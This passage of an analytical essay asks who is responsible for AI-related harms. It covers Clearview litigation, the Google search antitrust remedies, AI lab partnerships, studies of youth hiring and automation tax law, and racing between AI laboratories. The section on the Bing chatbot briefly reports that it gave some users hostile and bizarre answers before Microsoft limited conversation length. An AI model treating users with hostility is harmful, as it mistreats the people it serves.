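American courts have had more influence over Clearview, mainly because the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets residents sue a company that collects their face scans without consent. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the Act to obtain a settlement in May 2022. A court order now permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except as the Illinois law allows, and Clearview had to let Illinois residents opt out.

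This is the clearest example of a decision against Clearview that took effect, though how much it changed is harder to say. Clearview admitted no liability, paid no damages and agreed to pay only $250,000 in lawyers' fees. One of its lawyers said the settlement required no material change to its business.

People from across the United States also brought a class action, naming Ton-That and Schwartz as defendants alongside the company. Under the Illinois law, a company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Clearview's estimated value was about $225 million in January 2024, so paying $1,000 each to 225,000 Illinois residents would have taken the company's entire value. The retired judge who mediated the talks said Clearview could not pay even tens of millions.

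The two sides therefore agreed that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million on that estimate. The deal would not require Clearview to stop scraping. Two class members objected that victims would earn more as Clearview invaded more people's privacy. According to Biometric Update, 23 state attorneys general also opposed the deal.

Hamilton and his colleagues threw out the settlement on 13 July 2026, mainly because it gave ten shares to each Illinois resident and only one to each person in most other states, who had no separate representation in the negotiations. The judges thought a settlement without a ban on scraping could be fair, since Clearview was unlikely to agree to a ban and the claims outside Illinois were weak. The case went back to the trial court with no ruling on whether either founder was at fault.

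### Facebook's directors and the $5 billion settlement

A company's board can also be at fault for how it oversees the people who collect data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and in March 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it was investigating Facebook. Facebook settled in 2019 for $5 billion. The scandal involved the trade in personal data, a concern raised in the 2019 article, though it had little to do with AI.

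Shareholders had already sued Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders on the company's behalf in 2018. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025) reports that they accused the directors of failing to correct repeated privacy violations and, after the FTC settlement, of overpaying to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. PPC Land reports that the shareholders collected more than 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses before the trial. The parties settled on the trial's second day, in July 2025.

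The defendants agreed to pay $190 million, though the shareholders had once sought $8 billion (Hals). The money came from insurance, and all of it except the lawyers' share went to Meta, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy monitoring, protect employees who report problems and adopt a code of conduct for directors. Scott+Scott's *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta*, an announcement by one of the shareholders' law firms, says the Delaware court has approved the deal.

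The judge therefore never decided what the directors had known about the violations, or whether they had spent company money to protect Zuckerberg. Even if the shareholders had won at trial, the users whose data had leaked would have received nothing, because the suit concerned damage to Facebook and its shareholders.

### The role of legislatures

The United States still has no general federal law on face recognition. Hamilton wrote that the objectors in the class action had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated, and that "the political branches" should weigh the company's dangers against its benefits. Congress has known about Clearview since at least 2020, and could have required companies to get consent before turning a photograph into a faceprint, or police to get a warrant before running a search. In 2026 it was still debating a privacy bill,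 and a biometric bill in New York had passed only the state senate.

The Illinois legislature has protected people's biometric data, but it has also limited that protection. Its 2008 law exempts government contractors, which helps explain why the ACLU settlement left Clearview's police business alone. In 2024 the legislature limited damages to one payment per person, however many times a company had scanned them. A federal appeals court ruled in April 2026 that this limit also applies to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

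Some evidence suggests that more laws would have made a difference. When other states passed biometric privacy laws, Clearview extended its opt-out programme to their residents or stopped doing business there. Europe has little power to enforce its stricter law against a company in New York, and Congress, which could regulate the company, has not passed a similar law. A federal law would not have stopped foreign services like PimEyes, but it could have controlled what Clearview collected and what American agencies bought. It would need to do more than copy the states' opt-outs, which help only people who know that Clearview exists.

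## Market concentration: Google's search monopoly and the AI partnerships

Clearview and PimEyes were small companies, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought AI might increase returns to scale and so favour big ones. A company has increasing returns to scale if its costs per customer fall, or its product improves, as it grows. Such a market can end up with one dominant company even if nobody has behaved badly. Internet search looks like a clear example, but in August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had kept its search monopoly unlawfully, through contracts that made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers.

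### How size becomes an advantage

A search engine or a large AI model costs a great deal to build before anyone uses it. If F is that fixed cost, c the cost of answering one query and q the number of queries, then

average cost per query = F/q + c

Suppose the fixed cost F is $1 billion and the cost of each additional query c is 0.1 cents. A company that answers 10 billion queries pays 10.1 cents for each, while one that answers 100 billion pays 1.1 cents. Doubling to 200 billion saves only another half a cent per query. Scale therefore gives a company a large advantage over a tiny rival but only a slight one over a rival half its size, so it matters a lot whether anything stops rivals from growing.

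Search engines also improve with use, because more users supply more data about which results people want, and better results attract more users. The effect is strongest for unusual searches. Google handled nearly 90% of US queries in 2020 and Microsoft's Bing about 6%, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). If 20 people searched for a rare disease, Google would receive about 18 of those searches and could compare what people clicked on. Bing would receive about one, and that person might have clicked on the wrong result.

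In generative AI, which produces text or images on request, the comparable advantages are computing power and the money to pay for it. Training a model is a fixed cost like F, but a company can sometimes avoid it by downloading a model that another developer has trained. Perplexity, which sells an AI "answer machine", adapts models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### What Google paid for

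Mehta accepted much of Google's account of its success, writing that the company had hired thousands of skilled engineers, innovated consistently and built the best search engine in the industry. But most people keep whatever search engine comes with their device, and Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its engine the default and not to preload a rival. These payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021, nearly four times all its other search-specific costs combined.

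Apple was Google's most important partner. Google paid it about $20 billion in 2022, according to The Stack. Trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) list the terms of the agreement as amended in 2016. Apple's browser, Safari, sent all searches to Google by default, and Apple received 36% of the net advertising revenue. Neither side could end the deal at will. Apple had to keep its use of Google in Safari "substantially similar" to what it had been in September 2016, and the two companies promised to cooperate in defending the agreement.

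A less profitable rival would struggle to match Google's payments to Apple. If Safari searches would earn Google $100 and the rival $40, the rival would have to give Apple 90% of its revenue to match Google's $36 payment.

In his ruling, Mehta linked Google's scale to its contracts. Exclusive defaults brought Google queries that rivals might otherwise have received, and without those queries the rivals could not improve enough to challenge it. Mehta also found that the contracts discouraged other companies from investing in search, and that Google had used its power to charge advertisers more for text ads than a competitive market would have allowed. He rejected some other claims, including the allegation that Google had a monopoly in search advertising as a whole.

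### Google's choices and Apple's

Google LLC was the only defendant, so the ruling does not assign fault to individuals. Still, a company is unlikely to spend $26 billion a year without its senior executives' approval. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, both later testified about AI and search.

The record is weaker on what Google's managers thought the contracts would do to competition. Mehta decided he did not need to find anticompetitive intent. Google had also failed to preserve employees' chat messages, though he declined to punish it for this. The missing messages might have helped or hurt Google, but without them outsiders know less about its managers' motives.

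There is better evidence that Google could have paid for placement without requiring exclusivity, which Mehta's remedy now prohibits. Google told him during the remedy hearings that it had already removed the exclusionary terms from its existing contracts, which suggests it could have managed without them earlier.

Google answers that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, chose to design browsers with a single default search engine. This is a reasonable point about shared responsibility. Apple could have designed Safari differently, and it took a large share of the revenue for keeping Google as the default. A partner that depended on Google's money had less freedom. Mehta later found that a complete ban on payments would substantially harm Google's partners and could cripple some of them. Google still entered the contracts deliberately, even though other companies were willing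 participants.

### Would Google have dominated anyway?

Google makes a version of the no-difference claim in its appeal. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its customers would have chosen a rival without the agreements. It attributes its success to innovation, investment and "just working harder".

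The arsonist in the forest could have asked the same but-for question. American antitrust law does not require the government to reconstruct the market that would have existed without the contracts. In a 2001 case against Microsoft, the appeals court now hearing Google's case held that the conduct need only look reasonably capable of contributing significantly to keeping the monopoly. Google can therefore be liable even if it would have won most users fairly.

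Google is probably right that it would have remained the largest search engine for some time without the contracts. It already had 80% of US queries in 2009, and its product was better. No rival had taken market share from it by September 2025, more than a year after the ruling. But a rival that has been short of data for a decade cannot catch up as soon as a court criticises the contracts, and even a modest competitor might have limited the price of text ads. The no-culprit claim fails here. The no-difference claim is plausible as applied to Google's lead, but much weaker as applied to how dominant Google became.

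### The regulators' delay

Competition authorities could also have acted sooner. The FTC, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, investigated Google's search business and closed the inquiry in 2013. In a memorandum, FTC staff had favoured suing on some points, but the commissioners made the decision. The Justice Department and 11 states did not sue over the default contracts until October 2020, and 38 states filed a similar case that December.

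The commissioners cannot claim ignorance, because staff had warned them, but the warning does not prove that a lawsuit would have succeeded. A case in 2013 might also have left the default contracts in place. The consequences of waiting are clearer, since by the 2024 ruling Google had used exclusive defaults for more than a decade and its share of US queries had risen from 80% to nearly 90%. If scale improves a product as strongly as the structural account suggests, regulators have more reason to act early.

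### The remedy and generative AI

Mehta announced his remedies on 2 September 2025. No witness at the 2023 trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedy hearings made it a central issue. By then, chatbots were answering questions that people had previously typed into Google. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) therefore applies to Gemini, Google's chatbot, as well as to search.

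| Subject | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Exclusive contracts | Google may not make them for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app |
| Payments for placement | Google may still pay, but may not make payment for one product depend on placing another, or on keeping a product in place for more than a year |
| Chrome and Android | Google keeps both |
| Data | Google must share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors, but no advertising data |
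| Search results and text ads | Google must supply them to qualified competitors, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Choice screens | Google need not ask users to pick a search engine |
| Investments | Google need not report them |

The judgment lasts six years. Under it, for example, Google may pay a phone maker to install Gemini but may not stop the company from also installing ChatGPT.

Access to search data matters in AI because chatbots use search to keep their answers accurate. In this technique, called grounding, a program looks up relevant pages and gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked Google for a grounding partnership, and Google declined. OpenAI found other suppliers' search results unsatisfactory and started building its own index. Google agreed to supply search results to Meta for grounding, and it gives its own Gemini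 app parts of its search features that outside customers cannot get. An advantage in search can carry over into AI in this way, but Google decides who gets access and on what terms.

The data-sharing rules have had little effect so far. The judgment came into force on 3 February 2026, but in May, according to MacRumors, the five-member technical committee Mehta set up had not yet settled licence terms, privacy safeguards or the test for a qualified competitor. At a hearing on 30 October, Mehta expressed concern that the preparations were still delayed, as reported in Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026).

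Google wants the appeals court to overturn the ruling, or at least to exclude generative AI companies such as OpenAI from the shared data. It says these companies are succeeding without its help. The other side wants tougher terms. The states argue that without a ban on paying to be the default, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). Academics, campaign groups and rivals have also called the remedies modest and warned that Google could still dominate search and AI (Koenig, *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*, 2026). The court will hear arguments in January 2027, along with an appeal in a case against Meta (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

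### Why the FTC lost against Meta

Facebook, as Meta was then called, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC sued in 2020, accusing the company of buying competitors that threatened it. The complaint included unusually direct evidence of motive, a 2008 email in which Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete".

On 18 November 2025 the federal judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta did not have a monopoly in social networking, according to Associated Press' *FTC says it will appeal Meta antitrust decision* (2026). He considered the market at the time of trial, when Meta faced competition from TikTok and YouTube. On appeal, the FTC says he should have considered the market at the time it sued, according to Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026). Meta replies that people now use its apps differently, and that friends' posts make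 up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's, as reported in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

This case suggests that scale doesn't make a monopoly permanent. Meta had billions of users and benefited from network effects, since each user makes a social network more useful to others. TikTok still found an audience by offering videos from strangers instead of posts from friends. But it belonged to ByteDance, a large Chinese company, so its success doesn't show that a small start-up could have done the same.

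The ruling also shows why motive alone is not enough for liability. Boasberg did not find that Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp for good reasons, or that the purchases had done no harm. If the purchases let Meta avoid competition for several years, users lost something in those years even if TikTok later restored the competition. Regulators share responsibility for that delay. They did not oppose the purchases when Facebook made them, as Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions* notes, and the FTC sued eight years after the first.

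### Cloud companies and AI laboratories

Large technology firms can also gain influence over AI without buying a laboratory. They lend or invest money, and the laboratory uses their cloud computing services (data centres rented over the internet). By the time of the Google trial in 2023, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. Google has invested in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

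FTC staff published a study of AI partnerships in January 2025, covering Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The investors received financial stakes and some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The laboratories agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that these terms could make it expensive for a laboratory to change cloud supplier, give an investor sensitive information about the laboratory's technology and business, and leave other developers short of computing power. The study did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

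The investors and laboratories had authority over these terms, and regulators had authority to investigate them. Since the study and the Google ruling, none of them can plausibly claim to be unaware of the risks. But those warnings came after the companies signed the original deals, so they count more heavily against anyone who renews the same terms than against those who first agreed to them.

It is less clear that the partnerships have reduced competition. In 2025 Mehta found the generative AI market "highly competitive". Investors were supplying plenty of money, and OpenAI had recently raised another $40 billion. An expert witness said entrants such as DeepSeek and xAI's Grok had joined the top ten models within about six months. Laboratories had also found several ways to reach users. Apple put ChatGPT into its devices in exchange for a share of revenue, and Motorola agreed to preload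 Perplexity on new phones under a non-exclusive contract.

Users were more concentrated than this list of competitors suggests. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of the US chatbot market in December 2024. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI more than 200 million and Gemini about 140 million. These figures are old for a fast-moving market, but they show that one company can have most of the users even when it has many competitors. OpenAI led the market although it had needed a large partner's money, and Google trailed it despite its size.

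Safer terms were possible, since an investor can hold shares without demanding exclusivity or access to confidential plans. A laboratory with several willing investors can refuse such conditions, but one that badly needs computing power may have much less choice. Regulators could help by examining every large AI investment, though their tools are limited. The plaintiffs in the search case wanted Google to report its investments, but Mehta refused because the request was unrelated to the search contracts.

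If Google had declined to invest in Anthropic, another rich company would probably have supplied much of the money, so Google's refusal would have done little to reduce AI laboratories' dependence on large technology firms. But each investor decides what terms to demand in return for its money. Microsoft cannot excuse an exclusivity clause in its contract with OpenAI by pointing out that OpenAI would have needed computing power from somebody.

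## Lost jobs: employers, tax law and legislatures

A judge could trace Google's dominance partly to contracts the company signed. Lost jobs are harder to trace because many employers each decide whom to hire. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that AI might make it more attractive to replace workers with capital, meaning machines and software. Economists can now look for that effect in payroll records and surveys, and they disagree about whether it exists.

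### What has happened to young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

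The 19% gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because 19% of young workers lost theirs. Young people already in those jobs left or lost them less often than before. Total employment in their age group fell by only about 2%, and employment across the whole sample rose by 6%. Someone who is dismissed knows which employer did it, but a graduate who would have found work in 2021 and can't now cannot know which employer would have hired her.

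Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown that AI is the cause. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. Their best evidence that AI is responsible is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

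Data from a government household survey are less alarming. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Their unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The findings held when Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching.

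Both findings can be right. If a graduate who hoped to write software ends up managing a restaurant instead, the unemployment rate does not rise, but the payroll data include one fewer programmer.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners they rarely meet, so the spread of remote work after 2020 could also have made them prefer experienced staff. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Tested separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect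 of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data. Doing so reduced the gap for the youngest workers from about 18 points to only 15. The teams may disagree partly because they counted different things. Lambert and Schindler studied the mix of junior and senior hires up to 2025, while the payroll study counted everyone employed up to mid-2026. Neither study observed an employer deciding to use AI instead of hiring someone.

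Other research is just as divided. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work (The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment as Low-Hire, Low-Fire Job Market Continues*). The Harvard economist David Deming also favours that explanation, because junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT appeared (OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026)). Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, found no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations (Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026)). But *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that, since language models arrived, job-finding rates had fallen further for workers with high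 AI exposure than for others.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody has established by how much. The answer affects whom to hold responsible. If remote work caused most of the decline, the relevant decision makers are managers who let people work from home without arranging to train newcomers. Lambert and Schindler think better management can solve this problem.

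### How a rival's price can force the choice

On the structural account, each firm replaces workers because its competitors do. Suppose two companies each charge other businesses $8.50 to process an invoice. Clerks cost $5 per invoice and everything else costs $3. New software can do the clerks' work for $2 per invoice. The table gives a company's profit per invoice at three market prices.

| What the company does | Cost per invoice | Profit at $8.50 | Profit at $7.50 | Profit at $5.50 |
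|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all its clerks | $8.00 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | −$2.50 |
| Keeps half its clerks | $6.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Uses only software | $5.00 | $3.50 | $2.50 | $0.50 |

If the rival switches to software and charges $7.50, a company that keeps all its clerks must lose money on every invoice or lose its customers. Its manager can truthfully say that competition has made it impossible to keep everyone. But the company could keep half of them and still earn twice its old profit. It loses that option only if the rival cuts its price much further. The rival was making money when it replaced its clerks, so it can't claim that competition made it impossible to keep them.

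### A trap that works through lost customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes another pressure to automate, one that exists even if no competitor cuts its prices. People who lose their pay buy less. A company that automates a job keeps all the savings on wages, but its competitors bear most of the lost sales.

Let s be the saving from automating one job, ℓ the sales that the whole industry loses as a result, N the number of equally large companies, and k a measure of how quickly automation gets harder as a company does more of it. Each company considers only its own share of the lost sales, ℓ/N. It therefore automates a larger fraction of its jobs than would be best for all the companies together:

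fraction each company chooses = (s − ℓ/N)/k

fraction that maximises joint profit = (s − ℓ)/k

In one of their illustrations, software costs $30 for every $100 of wages it replaces, so s is 70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. With five companies and k set at 100, each company automates 63% of its jobs, although all five would profit more by stopping at 35%. If only one stops at 35%, it makes less profit than it would by automating as much as the others.

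This model gives an individual company a weaker excuse than the invoice example does. The most profitable fraction of work for each company to automate is the same whatever its competitors choose, so it would automate even if they did not. Its competitors also don't take over its work, so a company that holds back saves its own employees' jobs, though it earns less profit. The no-difference claim therefore fails for those employees in this model.

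A legislature could remove the trap by taxing each automated job at the amount of the loss the company passes on to its competitors. Here that tax is $28 for every $100 of wages, and it would reduce the fraction to 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would not remove the trap, and that a voluntary agreement would not hold because each company would gain by breaking it.

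The result depends heavily on the spending assumption. An insurance clerk, for example, does not spend half her income on insurance. If workers spent 1% of their income on their own industry's products, each company would automate only about half a percentage point more than the joint optimum. The trap could be serious if layoffs spread through the whole economy, but this is not visible in the payroll data so far.

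### What employers said about their cuts

Some companies have cut thousands of jobs at once and named AI as the reason. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of those roles unnecessary. He predicted that "within the next year, the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion".

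Dorsey's prediction is a claim about replaceability, since it implies that other companies will soon make similar cuts, but it also implies that most had not yet made them. By his account, Block looks more like the first company to switch to software than one that has to match a competitor's price. Block may have expected its competitors to follow, which is a reason to move early, but a company acting on a forecast has more freedom than one already losing customers.

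Salesforce, which makes business software, replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. It sells these agents to other companies, so it had a commercial interest in showing that they could do the work.

Companies have other reasons to credit AI. A firm that hired too many people or has weak sales can make layoffs sound like progress. Fairlie and Wu report that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called AI a convenient scapegoat and argued that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do any of the jobs firms were cutting. He invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in defending the technology, and the date he gives is before Block's announcement. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now than it has.

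The payroll data partly support these doubts. If AI were causing many layoffs, young workers in exposed jobs should be losing their jobs more often, but the rate at which they left or lost jobs fell at least as much as it did for the least exposed workers. This is weak evidence about any particular company, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite tentative evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

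Employers who use AI do not always cut jobs. A Danish study summarised by Lambert and Schindler linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on hours or earnings two years after ChatGPT's release. In the American payroll data, about 30% of the occupations most exposed to AI employed more young people in June 2026 than in November 2022. These comparisons weaken the claim that AI forces every manager to cut jobs, although the Danish study covers older tools and neither comparison separates out firms whose rivals had already cut prices.

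An executive who announces thousands of layoffs clearly has authority over the decision and knows what will happen to the workers. This does not make the decision wrong, because a company has no general duty to keep paying for work it no longer needs. But an executive who blames AI for cuts that have another cause is responsible for misleading people, whatever competitors do.

### The tax advantage of machines

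Legislators influence these decisions by taxing workers and machines differently. *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the effective US tax rate on labour, after deductions and allowances, is 25.5% to 33.5%. It estimates that the rate on software and equipment was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

Suppose a clerk would do a job for no less than $50,000 after tax, and a software supplier would do the same work for no less than $66,000 after tax. Suppose also that the tax on labour is 30%, and that each tax is calculated as a share of what the employer pays.

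| | Amount received after tax | Employer's cost in the 2010s | Employer's cost after 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $50,000 | $71,429 | $71,429 |
| Software | $66,000 | $73,333 | $69,474 |

In this example, the employer would have kept the clerk in the 2010s. After 2017, the software would cost the employer about $2,000 less than the clerk, although without taxes it would cost $16,000 more. Congress changed the employer's decision by changing the tax, and no competitor was involved.

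The main instrument was bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct much or all of the cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the year of purchase instead of spreading the deduction over the equipment's useful life. Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) traces most of the fall in the tax rate to such provisions in laws passed between 2002 and 2017, under presidents George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump.

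The size of the effect on jobs is uncertain. In the March 2020 draft of *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that ideal taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by 5.85%. The published version lowered this to 4.02%, and put the gain from more modest reforms at 1.14% to 1.96%. They did not recommend simply taxing all capital more, because better equipment for tasks that machines already do can increase the demand for workers elsewhere. In the draft, they preferred a tax on automating tasks that people do almost as cheaply.

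Their critics dispute the diagnosis. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that a related report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology misjudged both the relative taxes and the link between automation and employment (ITIF 2020). The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* uses the example of self-checkout machines to argue that shop workers freed from the till can do other useful things.

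Defenders of bonus depreciation can also point out that employers already deduct wages in the year they pay them, so an immediate write-off treats spending on machines the same way. And the tax break may create jobs in the places that use it most. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of US counties that found employment 2% higher where businesses were more exposed to bonus depreciation. Congress called its 2002 law the Job Creation and Worker Assistance Act, and the county evidence suggests that its hope of creating jobs was reasonable.

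Congress was better informed when it revisited the write-off in 2025. Under the 2017 law, the full write-off had been shrinking since 2023 and was due to end in 2027. That July, Congress made the full write-off permanent and also let companies deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development, immediately instead of over five years. The warning about automation had by then been public for five years, and legislators could have heeded it by letting the write-off expire on schedule.

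Letting the write-off expire might still have done little for a clerk whose employer replaces her with a chatbot. Companies often rent AI by subscription, and the ordinary rules let them deduct a subscription in the year they pay for it. The write-off matters more to whoever buys the computers that run the chatbot. For the employer, much of the remaining tax advantage of replacing her comes from the taxes on her pay, which Congress could also lower, though at a much greater cost in revenue.

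### Laws on automated dismissal

Legislators have also begun to regulate how employers use AI to dismiss people. In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made only by AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, objecting that its restrictions on employers were too broad. Since 2018, the GDPR has generally given people in Europe a right not to have software alone make decisions that seriously affect them.

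Such laws make it harder for an employer to say that the computer decided. For example, they protect a warehouse worker whom a faulty program marks as too slow, because a person has to take responsibility for the decision. But a manager can still replace an entire department with software by reviewing a list of names and signing it. Dismissal laws also don't help people who are never hired, and the payroll data suggest that most of the harm to young workers comes from not being hired.

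### How far the no-culprit claim holds

Of the harms in the 2019 article examined so far, the hiring slowdown best fits the claim that no one is to blame. An employer who hires three graduates instead of four because software now does some of the work does not wrong the fourth. The employer doesn't know who that person is and cannot foresee what thousands of other employers will do. Iris Marion Young's reasons for not blaming ordinary market participants apply well here, and would even if AI explained the whole slowdown.

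Congress differs from those employers because it sets the tax code for all of them and can see the national figures. Its members could not have known in 2002 what bonus depreciation would do to entry-level work two decades later. In 2025 they had a warning and a cheaper alternative, but also respectable evidence that the tax break created jobs. Their choice was therefore contestable but not plainly culpable. If better evidence shows that the tax code is causing job losses and Congress still leaves it alone, the harm will become what McKeown calls avoidable structural injustice.

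## Competition between AI laboratories: who could have slowed down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at leading AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter arguing that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down on its own. According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

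On this argument, if a laboratory stops to make its models safer, its rivals overtake it, and the most advanced models then come from less careful companies. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work while the world becomes no safer. The loss matters for blame because a company can hardly afford a safer option that would ruin it. The no-difference claim is that the world would be no safer, which could be true even if the company lost little by pausing.

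### When racing pays

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the argument as a prisoner's dilemma to criticise it. In this game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The table shows the payoff to one of two laboratories. The column for d = 0 uses the paper's numbers, which only rank the outcomes. The other two columns add the assumption that each laboratory that races creates a danger that lowers both laboratories' expected payoffs by d.

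| This laboratory | Its rival | No danger (d = 0) | Some danger (d = 1.5) | Great danger (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | −1 | −4 |

If its rival slows down, a laboratory does better by racing when 4 − d > 3, so when d is below 1. If its rival races, it does better by racing when 2 − 2d > −d, so when d is below 2. The claim that a laboratory always does worse by slowing down holds only when d is below 1. When d is above 2, a laboratory does better by slowing down even if its rival races.

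When d is between 1 and 2, a laboratory does best by matching its rival. At 1.5, for example, it gains by slowing if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to slow too. Throughout the range from 1 to 2, trustworthy evidence that the rival is slowing could end the race without any penalty for cheating.

The cost d includes only harm to the laboratories themselves, but most victims of an AI disaster would be other people. Racing can therefore be profitable for a company even if the total harm is many times its profit. Its managers could truthfully say that slowing down would cost them money, but the owner of a polluting factory could say the same about installing a filter.

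The table also makes the choice look final. Real laboratories can stop for a few weeks, watch what their rivals do and start again.

### ChatGPT, Bing and OpenAI's board

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then one of its directors, said on *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that the board had learned of the release from Twitter. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic's decision shows that a laboratory could choose to wait. As the no-difference claim predicts, its restraint did not stop ChatGPT from starting a race.

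Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Bing had only a small share of searches, so Microsoft had much to gain from a race and little to lose. Within ten days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations because the chatbot had given some users hostile and bizarre answers. Nadella's remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition had left Microsoft no choice, though it doesn't show that he knew of these faults before the launch.

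On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not make the staff stay or stop Microsoft from hiring them.

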